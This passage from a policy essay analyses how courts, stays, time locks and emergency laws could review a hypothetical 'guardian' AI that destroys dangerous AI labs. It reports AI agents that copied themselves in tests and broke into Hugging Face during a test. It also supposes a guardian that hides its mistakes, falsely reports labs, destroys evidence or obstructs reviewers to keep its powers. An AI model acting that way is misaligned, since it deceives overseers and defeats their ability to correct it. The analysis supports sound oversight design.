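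Judges have avoided weighing the risk of global catastrophe against the harm of delaying a project. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. An appeals court upheld the dismissal two years later, holding that a speculative fear of future harm did not give the men the right to sue.

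The American requirement of likely harm would exclude such claims too, but it would exclude a 10 percent risk of catastrophe as well, which is far too high to ignore. For a guardian, the quality of the evidence would be a better filter. A judge could consider a small probability if it came from a long record of earlier alarms, or from tests that outsiders had repeated, such as trials in which a model copied itself 3 times in 100. This would rule out a prediction of extinction based on a chain of guesses.

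This filter could miss a danger that nobody yet knows how to test for. Judges could partly deal with that by ordering a short pause while a test is developed, since a pause does little harm, but refusing to allow destruction on the same evidence. They should also count the risk that bombing a foreign laboratory starts a war, which means both sides of the formula include a small chance of an enormous loss.

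### LaGrand and the order that failed

A correct decision has no effect if it comes too late or the enforcer ignores it. Walter LaGrand and his brother Karl were Germans who had lived in the United States since childhood. Police in Arizona arrested them in 1982 over an attempted bank robbery in which the manager died, and a court later sentenced both to death. According to the International Court of Justice's summary, *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America) (Merits)* (2001), the authorities did not tell the brothers of their treaty right to contact the German consulate. By the time they learned of this right from others, they could no longer raise the point under US law.

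Arizona executed Karl on February 24, 1999. According to *Dissenting opinion of Judge Buergenthal*, Germany asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to intervene at 7:30 p.m. Hague time on March 2, some 27 hours before Walter's scheduled execution. The court's vice-president met both governments at nine the next morning, and Germany asked for an order without a hearing. Later that day, the ICJ (1999) unanimously told the United States to do everything it could to keep Walter alive until the court had decided the case, but Arizona executed him the same day.

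The court acted this quickly by forgoing a hearing, and Schwebel (1999), in *Separate Opinion of President Schwebel*, objected that it had heard only Germany's side. A guardian could make the same objection if a judge suspended its action without looking at its evidence, and a dangerous model might escape because of the stay. An urgent stay should therefore prevent only the irreversible act and leave any hold in place until the judge has heard the guardian.

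Two years later the court found, by thirteen votes to two, that the United States had violated the order. The ICJ's *The Court finds that the United States has breached its obligations* (2001) notes that this was the first time the court had held such orders to be legally binding. Before the execution, the US government had argued that they were not. The ruling came too late to help Walter LaGrand, but it may help later prisoners.

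The order also had to go through the national government, which the court told to send it to Arizona's governor. A guardian's operators might be just as slow to carry out a court's order to call off an attack, or might have no means of stopping the guardian. It would be safer to connect the court directly to the equipment that carries out irreversible acts, so that a stay blocks the equipment whatever the guardian decides. The equipment would have to check the court's digital signature, since otherwise a dangerous laboratory could protect itself with a forged stay.

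### Ten months for a flock of ostriches

A stay can also delay enforcement without leaving the target any better off. On December 31, 2024, Canada's food inspection agency ordered Universal Ostrich Farms in British Columbia to kill its roughly 400 ostriches by February 1, after tests on dead birds found avian flu. On January 31 a federal judge granted a stay, because killing the birds would have made the farm's legal challenge pointless.

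The farm lost its case in May 2025 and its appeal in August, but further stays protected the birds each time it went to a higher court. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case on November 6, and the agency began shooting the birds that evening. The stays had delayed the killing until about nine months after the original deadline.

The farm remained under quarantine throughout, so the courts in effect combined a stay with a hold. The hold had gaps, and the agency fined the owners for breaking quarantine rules and failing to report the first deaths. Such gaps might be acceptable for ostriches, but much less so for an AI model that can copy itself in minutes.

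The courts also used the time mainly to decide whether the agency had acted lawfully. The owners wanted fresh tests to show that the surviving birds were healthy, but the agency refused. The nine-month wait therefore produced less evidence about the danger than a few days of testing might have. If a judge stays a guardian's attack on a laboratory, the order should also name who will test the model and set a deadline for their report. Otherwise the stay could end with no new evidence about the danger.

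### The second drilling moratorium

An enforcer may also repeat its action after the target wins an injunction. In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, drilling companies challenged the moratorium that the US Department of the Interior had imposed in late May 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon spill. A federal judge blocked it on June 22, and on July 12 the department replaced it with a new moratorium to the same effect.

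The judge held the department in contempt of court and awarded the companies more than $500,000 in legal fees. Perez recounts that an appeals court reversed the decision in 2013, because the injunction had covered only the original moratorium, not the department's power to impose another. By then, rigs had left the Gulf of Mexico and deepwater permits had fallen sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

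If a judge forbade a guardian to carry out "decision 14", the guardian could issue decision 15 in less than a second, with the same target and the same evidence. A useful injunction would therefore forbid destroying the target under any decision until the guardian brought new evidence to the judge. The injunction would need this exception because a laboratory that looked harmless on Monday might try to release its model on Thursday.

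### Stays on request and automatic stays

The courts in these cases worked at very different speeds.

| Case | Time needed for the first order | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| *American Cyanamid* (1973) | Almost five months from the application | An appeal court cancelled the injunction, and the House of Lords restored it |
| *American Hospital Supply* (1985) | About a month from the dispute | The defendant filed for bankruptcy |
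| *LaGrand* (1999) | About a day from the application | Arizona executed the prisoner anyway |
| *Hornbeck* (2010) | Under four weeks from the moratorium | The department imposed a new moratorium |
| Universal Ostrich Farms (2025) | A month from the cull order | The agency killed the birds nine months later |

All of these applicants had to persuade a court. That requirement makes it harder for a dangerous laboratory to get a stay, but it also leaves an innocent one unprotected until a judge has read its application. If the guardian needs only seconds to act, even the judges in The Hague would rule a day too late.

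Some laws avoid this by making the stay automatic. When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, most lawsuits against it stop at once, before any judge has considered the matter. This happened in Posner's case when the stapler company filed, and the company then had to ask the bankruptcy court to lift the stay so that it could pursue its own appeal. An automatic stay would protect an innocent laboratory at three in the morning, but it would also protect a dangerous one, which could program a computer to file the papers as soon as it detected the guardian.

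If nothing else restrained the laboratory, the fast danger in the earlier model would escape during a one-day stay about 21 percent of the time. The laboratory could also file again the next day, perhaps through a subsidiary.

Bankruptcy law limits both problems. Filing generally doesn't stop a government from enforcing its health and safety laws, so a factory owner cannot use bankruptcy to keep polluting. If an individual files again within a year of a failed case, the automatic stay normally ends after 30 days. After two failed cases in a year, a new filing triggers no automatic stay.

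An automatic stay against a guardian could have similar limits. It might block only irreversible acts, apply once for each alarm, and end after a day unless a judge extended it. A laboratory already under a hold would then gain little from a baseless filing. But the stay would take effect only if somebody filed for it, and a laboratory that doesn't know about the attack cannot file.

### A delay before irreversible acts

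A guardian's mandate can leave time to seek a stay by requiring the guardian to give notice of an irreversible act, or to wait between deciding on it and carrying it out. Notice alone is risky because a warned laboratory may move its model, just as a suspect warned of a search warrant may move evidence. The guardian should normally impose a hold first and then give notice. If even that would reveal too much, it could notify only the court and an advocate for the laboratory, and the advocate could ask for a stay.

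If a court were ready, an hour would be long enough for a judge on night duty to read a short application and extend the delay if anything looked doubtful. In that time, the laboratory's director could explain that a supposed escape was a backup, engineers could check whether a second sensor showed the same thing, and somebody might notice that the guardian had identified the wrong building. But each laboratory would need a lawyer on call with most of the application already written, because an hour is too short to find a lawyer.

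A day would allow a proper but hurried hearing. Both sides could appear by video, and outside testers could repeat the guardian's test on a fresh copy of the model. There might even be time for an appeal. The court would still often have to decide without knowing what had happened, since OpenAI took a day just to connect its July 19 alert with the intrusion at Hugging Face.

The next table shows how much each delay adds to the expected loss. It uses the fast danger (a hazard of 1 percent per hour), the slow danger (0.01 percent per hour) and the hold from the earlier model.

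| Delay | Fast danger, no hold | Fast danger, with a hold | Slow danger, no hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| One day | 214 | 23 | 2.4 |

If the guardian destroys every target, the expected loss from wrongful enforcement is 90, so a delay can reduce that loss by at most 90. Against a fast danger, an hour's delay without a hold is worthwhile if it lets judges save more than about 11 percent of the harmless targets. A day's delay with a hold is worthwhile if they save more than about 25 percent. A day's delay without a hold is never worthwhile against a fast danger, because it adds more expected loss than even perfect judges could prevent. All these figures assume that judges never protect a dangerous laboratory by mistake. If they protected one dangerous laboratory in a hundred and nothing else restrained it, the expected loss would rise by up to 10.

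The hold matters even more if the catastrophe is larger. If it were a hundred times as bad, an hour's delay would add 1,000 to the expected loss without a hold, but only about 50 with one. An hour's delay with a hold could still be worthwhile if judges saved more than 56 percent of the harmless targets.

A guardian might skip the delay if it were in a hurry, so the clock should be in a separate device that the guardian cannot alter. Banks fit time locks to their vaults for much the same reason, so that even a manager threatened by a robber can't open them early. The device controlling an irreversible act could record the guardian's request, notify the court, and remain locked until the delay had passed without a stay. If the guardian changed the target or the method, the clock would start again.

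An enemy could also take advantage of a fixed delay. A hostile state that knew a guardian must wait 24 hours could use that time to copy its own model to other countries, especially if no hold could reach its machines. The drafters could shorten the delay to a few minutes for such targets, but then a court could hardly grant a stay in time, and the only review would come after the act.

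## Acting first and reviewing afterwards

For more than a century, American law has let officials destroy some kinds of property without a hearing first, because the owner can sue afterwards. The leading case began on October 2, 1906, when Chicago health inspectors demanded that a cold-storage company hand over forty-seven barrels of poultry they believed had gone bad. A city ordinance required inspectors to destroy such food at once. The company refused and asked a federal court to stop the city.

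The company lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908). According to the decision, its lawyer had argued that there was no emergency, because the poultry would keep in cold storage until somebody could hold a hearing. He also argued that destroying the barrels would destroy the evidence of what was in them, so a later lawsuit would be hopeless.

Justice Rufus Peckham replied for the court that guarding the barrels during a hearing that might drag on would cost money, and that the barrels might disappear anyway. He left it to lawmakers to decide whether destroying bad food was too urgent to wait for a hearing. The owner was protected by being able to sue afterwards. The inspectors' opinion wasn't binding, so in that suit they would have to prove to a jury that the poultry had been unfit to eat.

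Peckham did not directly answer the point about evidence, but the burden of proof partly addresses it. The inspectors must prove that the poultry was bad and lose if nobody can tell any longer, so a careful inspector keeps a sample. The same rule would give the sponsors of a guardian AI a reason to save a copy of a model before destroying the machines it runs on.

A later lawsuit protects the owner only if somebody can be made to pay. The U.S. Supreme Court relied partly on an earlier Massachusetts case in which health officials had killed a horse they thought had glanders, a contagious disease. If the horse was healthy, the officials were personally liable. American courts have since given officials much more protection from such liability, and a guardian AI has no money to pay damages.

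Peckham's worry about guarding the barrels applies differently to AI. A guardian can lock a cluster's chips more easily than a city can guard a warehouse, but if the lock fails, a model can leave the cluster within minutes. The case therefore gives some support for destroying a cluster that nobody can keep under control, and much less for destroying one that is already locked.

The inspectors had also stopped the company's entire business until it handed over the barrels, although the company was storing about $2 million worth of other food. Peckham called this "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". A guardian that cut off a cloud company's whole network to make it hand over one customer's model would be doing much the same.

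### Conditions for postponing a hearing

The court became stricter in *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972). Margarita Fuentes had bought a stove and a stereo on instalments from Firestone and stopped paying during a dispute about repairs to the stove. Firestone filled in a form, a court clerk issued an order, and a deputy sheriff took both items from her home the same day. The justices ruled four to three that she should have had a hearing first.

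Justice Potter Stewart accepted that a hearing can wait in extraordinary situations, such as the seizure of contaminated food. But the seizure must be directly necessary to an important public interest, there must be a special need for very prompt action, and a government official must have decided, under a narrowly drawn law, that it was justified in the particular case. Stewart also doubted the theory behind the poultry case, because neither a later hearing nor damages can undo a wrongful taking.

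Suppose a guardian destroys a cluster that it believes is training a catastrophic model. Preventing a catastrophe is clearly an important public interest. But if locking the chips would contain the model, only the locking has to be done promptly, so destruction fails the first two conditions.

The condition about an official is harder to satisfy at any speed. A government could name a person to answer for the guardian, but someone who learns of a strike afterwards did not decide that it was justified. The official's earlier approval of the trigger would not meet the condition either, because it was a decision about a class of cases and Stewart wanted a decision about the particular case.

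Four years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court began deciding many such disputes by weighing competing interests instead of applying fixed conditions. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without an oral hearing. The court weighed how much he stood to lose, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how much a hearing would reduce it, and what the hearing would cost the government and the public. It ruled against him, partly because the decision depended mainly on medical reports and he would receive back pay if he won later. Justice William Brennan dissented, pointing out that Eldridge's family had meanwhile lost their home and furniture.

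The earlier figures (one alarm in ten real, losses of 10,000 and 100) give a rough test of this balance for the cluster. If a day-long hearing saves nine out of ten harmless clusters, it reduces the expected loss by 0.9 × 0.9 × 100, or 81. If the danger is fast and nothing restrains it, the hearing also adds about 222 to the expected loss, because the model may escape or the judge may wrongly protect it, so the hearing can wait until after the guardian acts. If the guardian has locked the chips, the lock and the hearing together add only about 33, and the guardian should hold the hearing before destroying anything.

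Both cases concern belongings and benefits, and in both the person who lost them was alive to contest the loss. If a strike would kill the night staff, the first factor to weigh is their lives, and a later hearing would be worthless to them. These rules also bind only governments. A private company that ran a guardian would instead face ordinary criminal and civil law, which seldom allows anyone to destroy a competitor's building.

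### Two American emergency laws

Lawmakers have sometimes passed over the fastest arrangement when deciding in advance who may act first. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an inspector who finds workers in imminent danger of death cannot close the workplace. The inspector warns the workers and the employer, and the Secretary of Labor may then ask a federal court for an order. The court can issue one without hearing the employer, but that order lasts no more than five days. If the secretary arbitrarily refuses to go to court, a worker can sue to make the secretary seek the order.

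The Clean Air Act gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) more power. If pollution presents an imminent and substantial danger and a lawsuit would be too slow to protect people, the agency may issue its own order, which takes effect at once. It must first consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its information. The order ends after 60 days unless the agency goes to court within that time. If it does, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court allows.

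Speed alone does not explain the difference, because a trench can collapse faster than polluted air usually spreads. One explanation is that workers can climb out of the trench once the inspector warns them, while a city's residents cannot avoid breathing the air. A warning might also be enough for a cooperative laboratory, in which case a guardian would not need the power to act alone. Congress has sometimes gone further where nobody will heed a warning. For example, a federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order the miners out immediately.

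Under the air-pollution law, the regulator acts first but must also start the later review, an advantage that a guardian's designers could copy. If the agency never brings its evidence to a judge, the order against a small factory is lifted on the sixty-first day, even if the factory has no lawyer.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9917. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) raised the concern that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to the attack on Hugging Face. But a draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so the attack can hardly have inspired the text, though it may have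 hurried the bill along.

Under that draft, the secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Other kinds, which can occur before anyone is hurt, include sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding a capability or action from a monitoring system, and pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended.

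None of these count if they happen in red-teaming, where people deliberately provoke a system's faults, or in other structured testing. A model that copied itself in 3 of 100 test trials would therefore not justify an order. The bill would let the department require companies to be able to respond to a "credible risk" with gentler measures, such as slowing a system or switching to an older version. But the secretary could use the emergency power only after an incident, which would be too late if the first incident were catastrophic.

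The July attack might not have qualified. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company could have argued that the attack was part of structured testing. The government could have answered that Hugging Face's production machines were not a test environment. The draft bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If judges read "technology" to mean one particular model, an unreleased model would fall outside the law, because it has earned nothing. The secretary could correct this in the yearly update of definitions that the bill requires.

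The order would resemble a hold. It would have to be proportionate, and the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the company would carry out the order, since the department would have no direct access to its servers. Under the bill, the company must do this "as soon as practicable". Even while cooperating, Anthropic needed more than four hours in June 2026.

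A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary has five days to decide, and if there is no reply, the request counts as refused. A company that was shut down at noon on Monday and used its full 48 hours might wait until noon the following Monday for the outcome.

The company can also take the order to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The draft sets no deadline for the judges and does not forbid them to suspend the order, so the company could ask for a stay under the usual tests, apparently without waiting for the secretary's answer. Oddly, the department would have to give a company notice and a chance for a hearing before fining it up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, but not before the shutdown itself, which could easily cost the company more.

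The emergency order has no expiry date. The table compares it with the two older laws.

| | Workplace danger | Air pollution | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the stop | A federal court | The EPA, if a lawsuit would be too slow | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| What permits it | A danger that could kill before ordinary enforcement works | An imminent and substantial danger | An incident that has already occurred |
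| Who must go to court | The regulator, before the stop | The regulator, within 60 days | The company, within 60 days |
| If nobody goes to court | No stop | The order ends | The order continues |

Under the air-pollution law, an order ends after sixty days unless the regulator defends it in court, whereas the bill gives the company sixty days to challenge an order. A company that missed this deadline could remain shut down for years without any judge having seen the evidence. Congress could fix this by adopting the air-pollution law's rule in the bill. The secretary must also send Congress a report after each order, but this is a weaker check because the bill does not require Congress to respond.

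The bill would have done little about the June dispute over Fable 5. Researchers had found the bypass by testing the model, and nobody had reported ten deaths or a loss of control, so the secretary would probably have lacked grounds for an order. But the bill does not change export controls, and officials could use them again. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's complaint that the government has enormous power over advanced AI without a coherent legal framework for using it. Even under the bill, officials in a hurry would have every reason to use export controls, which lack the written conditions attached to the secretary's orders.

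### Who should hold the switch

By contrast, the AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Republican Senator John Kennedy, would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch but let the company decide when to use it. On September 16, 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a further delay.

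A company doesn't need a hearing to stop its own model. It has little reason to stop a harmless one, but may have many reasons to leave a dangerous one running. When the first alert came on June 27, OpenAI had full control of its test, and its on-call staff let the test continue. Kennedy's bill would guarantee that an off switch existed, but would do little about someone deciding not to use it.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) criticised the kill-switch proposals for leaving unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The Kill Switch Act names the official who gives the order but is vaguer about what can be shut down and when. "Shut down such technology" could mean one model or every product built on it. A loss of control could include an AI system disobeying its operator in any "high-stakes context",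 so a minor fault in a hospital's scheduling program might qualify.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to use such a power quickly enough to stop an intrusion, and far more likely to misuse it. The July timetable supports his first prediction, since OpenAI took a week after the attack ended just to recognise its own agents. The second is harder to test because nobody has used the power, but an order without an expiry date makes misuse easier.

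A third proposal would let officials act earlier, such as by stopping a dangerous training run before any incident. Under the Frontier Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte and others introduced in July, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But the secretary would have to predict the harm, and a company can dispute a prediction much more plausibly than it can dispute ten deaths.

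None of these bills was close to passing that autumn. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Senate's AI bills had no timetable for a vote. In October, FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) still described the Kill Switch Act as a proposal and reported that lawmakers disagreed about who should have the final say. It also quoted Bill Gates, who considered a kill switch "not enough" and wanted continuous automated monitoring of advanced models. Detecting problems earlier through such monitoring would leave more time for review.

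### States that strike first

If a laboratory is in another country, no domestic court can usefully review a strike on it beforehand, because each country's courts have no authority over the other side. International law instead tries to define when a state may act alone. The classic standard comes from a dispute over a steamer called the *Caroline*, which was supplying rebels in Canada from the American side of the Niagara River in December 1837. British forces crossed the river at night, set the ship on fire and let it drift towards the falls. At least one American died.

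In 1841 the US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that a warning would have been useless, that its men could not have waited for daylight, and that seizing and holding the ship would not have been enough. Britain's envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the standard the following year and argued that the raid had met it, but he regretted that Britain had not apologised at once.

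Webster's demand about seizing the ship would rule out most strikes by a guardian that could impose a hold. His phrase about deliberation is less helpful, because a fast AI system could consider a case thoroughly in a second. Review depends on whether anybody else has time to consider it. With a review window of five hours, they plainly do, so a state that bombed the laboratory in the first minute would fail the test.

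Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor shows how little a later condemnation may accomplish. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel argued that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons, and that the attack had to come before the reactor started operating because bombing it later could spread radioactive material over the city. Twelve days after the attack, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it and said Iraq was entitled to redress. But the council imposed no sanctions, Israel did not compensate Iraq, and the reactor remained in ruins.

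The timing argument is serious, since delay can make a strike much more harmful. But the deadline was at least weeks away, so the council had time to meet. If Israel had gone to the council first, it would have lost surprise and probably the vote. A guardian built by one state would have the same incentive to skip a review it expected to lose.

People still disagree about whether the attack worked. Its defenders believe it kept Iraq from building a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that it instead drove Iraq to begin a determined secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War of 1991. The justification for the attack depended on whether it worked, and thirty years of review had not settled that, because nobody can observe what Iraq would have done with the reactor intact.

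*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter one another by threatening such attacks. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain a decisive lead through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying, then secretly spoil a training run, attack the power supply through computer networks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The paper also suggests building data centres far from cities, which would reduce the deaths from a strike.

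This approach is attractive because states can already do much of it without a treaty or world court, and nobody has to carry out the threat if it works. But sabotage must come before the feared AI exists, unlike nuclear retaliation, which responds to an attack that everyone can see. The saboteur therefore has to rely on intelligence about a rival's plans, and may mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for superintelligence.

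Secret sabotage also avoids review altogether. The Stuxnet computer worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and no government has officially admitted responsibility. The plant's engineers may have spent months blaming faulty equipment. A laboratory cannot contest an act of enforcement if it believes a cooling pump simply broke. If states adopted this form of deterrence, they could agree to report each act of sabotage to a neutral body within a day or so, but they would have the most reason to leave out the acts that most needed review.

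### What a late review can still change

After a wrongful strike, some of the guardian's other measures may still be in force. It may have locked the laboratory's other clusters, cut off its branch offices or barred its engineers from renting chips elsewhere. A reviewer can end these measures immediately and award compensation. The courts could do nothing for Walter LaGrand after his execution, but a guardian's target is usually an organisation, and part of it may survive.

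A late review can also correct the guardian's policy. The correction can reach every copy overnight, whereas a police force that learns its officers misread a certain situation has to retrain thousands of them. The guardian in the earlier example raised about 50 false alarms a year. If a fifth of those came from mistaking backups for escapes, fixing that fault after the first strike would spare about ten laboratories a year.

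The correction has to come quickly, because at 50 false alarms a year, a guardian that kept destroying its targets during a two-month inquiry would destroy eight or nine more harmless laboratories. The mandate could prevent this by limiting the guardian to reversible holds after any irreversible act, until the inquiry ends. If the inquiry finds a deeper fault, the people who wrote the mandate can make the restriction permanent for that kind of target or remove the power to destroy altogether.

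Reviewers also need to decide what counts as a mistake. In the poultry case, the inspectors would have been liable if the food had been good, even if they had honestly judged it bad. American courts are more forgiving when they review a police officer's use of force, and ask what a reasonable officer would have done with the information available at the time. If a guardian acts on a 10 percent suspicion, nine in ten of its strikes would be mistakes by the first standard, but each might be reasonable by the second if the suspected catastrophe were large enough.

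It would make sense to use both. A harmless laboratory should receive compensation without having to prove that anybody was careless. The guardian's policy should depend on its record over many cases. If it gives its alarms a 10 percent chance of being correct but only one in fifty is, it is badly calibrated, even if a reviewer can find no fault in any single decision.

That record is difficult to compile after a model has been destroyed, because no catastrophe follows whether the model was dangerous or harmless. The 1908 rule on the burden of proof helps here too. If an unexplained strike counts as wrongful, every failure to preserve the evidence worsens the guardian's record.

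### Penalties for an enforcer with nothing to lose

Unlike the inspectors in Chicago, a guardian has no personal reason to be careful. A review after the fact will therefore influence its next decision only if its developers design it to take penalties into account, for example by assigning a penalty to each strike that a court later finds wrongful.

In the running example, destroying the target has an expected loss of 90 and leaving it alone has one of 1,000. To make the guardian leave the target alone, the penalty L would have to satisfy

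0.9 × (100 + L) > 1,000,

so L would have to exceed about 1,011, ten times the harm of a wrongful strike. A penalty that large would be a poor idea anyway, because it would make the guardian ignore a one in ten chance of catastrophe.

A much smaller penalty is enough to steer the guardian towards a hold. Suppose the catastrophe is ten times worse, a loss of 100,000. Without a penalty, the guardian would prefer immediate destruction, with an expected loss of 90, to a hold followed by review, with an expected loss of about 227. A penalty of a little over 150 for destroying a harmless target without review reverses that preference. But the necessary penalty grows with the size of the catastrophe. If the guardian counts the catastrophe as a loss of 10 million, the penalty has to be more than 200 times the actual harm, so an ordinary penalty will have little effect on a guardian that thinks it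 is preventing extinction.

The threat of losing its powers might influence a guardian more than a fine would. A system designed to prevent catastrophes could calculate that losing its powers over a wrongful strike today would leave it unable to stop a real danger next year. But the same calculation gives it a reason to hide a mistake. It might report a harmless laboratory as dangerous, destroy the only copy of the model, or obstruct the reviewers. The more effective this penalty is, the more important it is for someone other than the guardian to keep the evidence.

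Penalties can still influence people. A company that had to pay for each wrongful strike would test its guardian more thoroughly, and an engineer who could go to prison for falsifying sensor records would be less likely to do it. This deterrence works months before the alarm, when people choose the guardian's sensors and triggers, but there may be nobody to deter when the guardian decides whether to strike.

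### Urgency that the guardian created

All these arrangements require an emergency, and someone has to decide whether there is one. In the poultry case, lawmakers decided that bad food was an emergency, and the inspector decided that this particular food was bad. If a guardian AI alone decides whether a particular case qualifies, it can gain its widest powers by declaring that there is no time to ask for approval.

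Constitutions have dealt with a similar problem in governments. In South Africa, a state of emergency lasts no more than 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority, and later ones need 60 percent of the members. Any competent court may also rule on the declaration's validity. A guardian could likewise declare an emergency lasting a few hours, and a separate body could decide whether to extend it. But the guardian could still do irreparable damage in those first few hours.

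During those hours the guardian might be responding to urgency it had itself caused. The US Supreme Court considered this problem in *Kentucky v. King* (2011). Police in Lexington had followed a suspected drug dealer into an apartment building and lost sight of him. They smelled marijuana outside one door, knocked loudly and announced themselves. When they heard movement inside, they concluded that somebody was destroying evidence and broke the door down without a warrant. They found Hollis King and drugs, but the suspect had gone into the apartment opposite.

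The court held, by eight votes to one, that police may rely on an emergency that their own conduct has caused, as long as they did not cause it by violating the Fourth Amendment or threatening to. Knocking is lawful, so it did not prevent the officers from relying on the emergency. Justice Ginsburg warned in dissent that officers could now knock, listen and break in even when they had plenty of time to get a warrant. The case returned to Kentucky's highest court, which ruled for King because the state had not shown that the sounds meant anyone was destroying evidence.

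A guardian could accidentally do what Ginsburg feared. Suppose it scans a laboratory's network, which its mandate allows. The laboratory's engineers think a thief is attacking them and move their model to a safer machine. The guardian mistakes the transfer for an escape and destroys both machines. Under the rule in *King*, the emergency would count as a reason to act without prior approval, because the scan that prompted the transfer was lawful.

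Some lower courts had used a stricter test, under which they considered whether the police had enough time and evidence to get a warrant before they created the emergency. Justice Samuel Alito rejected that test, partly because officers may have good reasons not to apply at the first opportunity. The stricter test is more practical for a guardian. Reviewers can use its logs to find, to the second, when it first had enough evidence to apply, and its designers can require it to apply at that point. If it detected the danger at noon and asked at 4:55 for permission to strike by five, reviewers could see that it had waited nearly five hours and left them five minutes to decide.

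However, refusing to let the guardian act would punish the people it protects for its delay. If a guardian had overlooked the June 27 warning and discovered the attack on Hugging Face only on July 11, it should still have been allowed to cut the agents' connections, because its negligence would not have justified leaving Hugging Face undefended. A workable rule would let a guardian respond with a hold, but not with destruction, when its own delay had caused the urgency, and would require its operators to explain the lost time afterwards. Where no hold is possible, the guardian's designers would have to choose between allowing destruction, which rewards the delay, and forbidding it, which risks the catastrophe. They could make that choice rarer by requiring the guardian to alert a human reviewer at the first sign of danger, long before it was confident enough to ask for permission to act.
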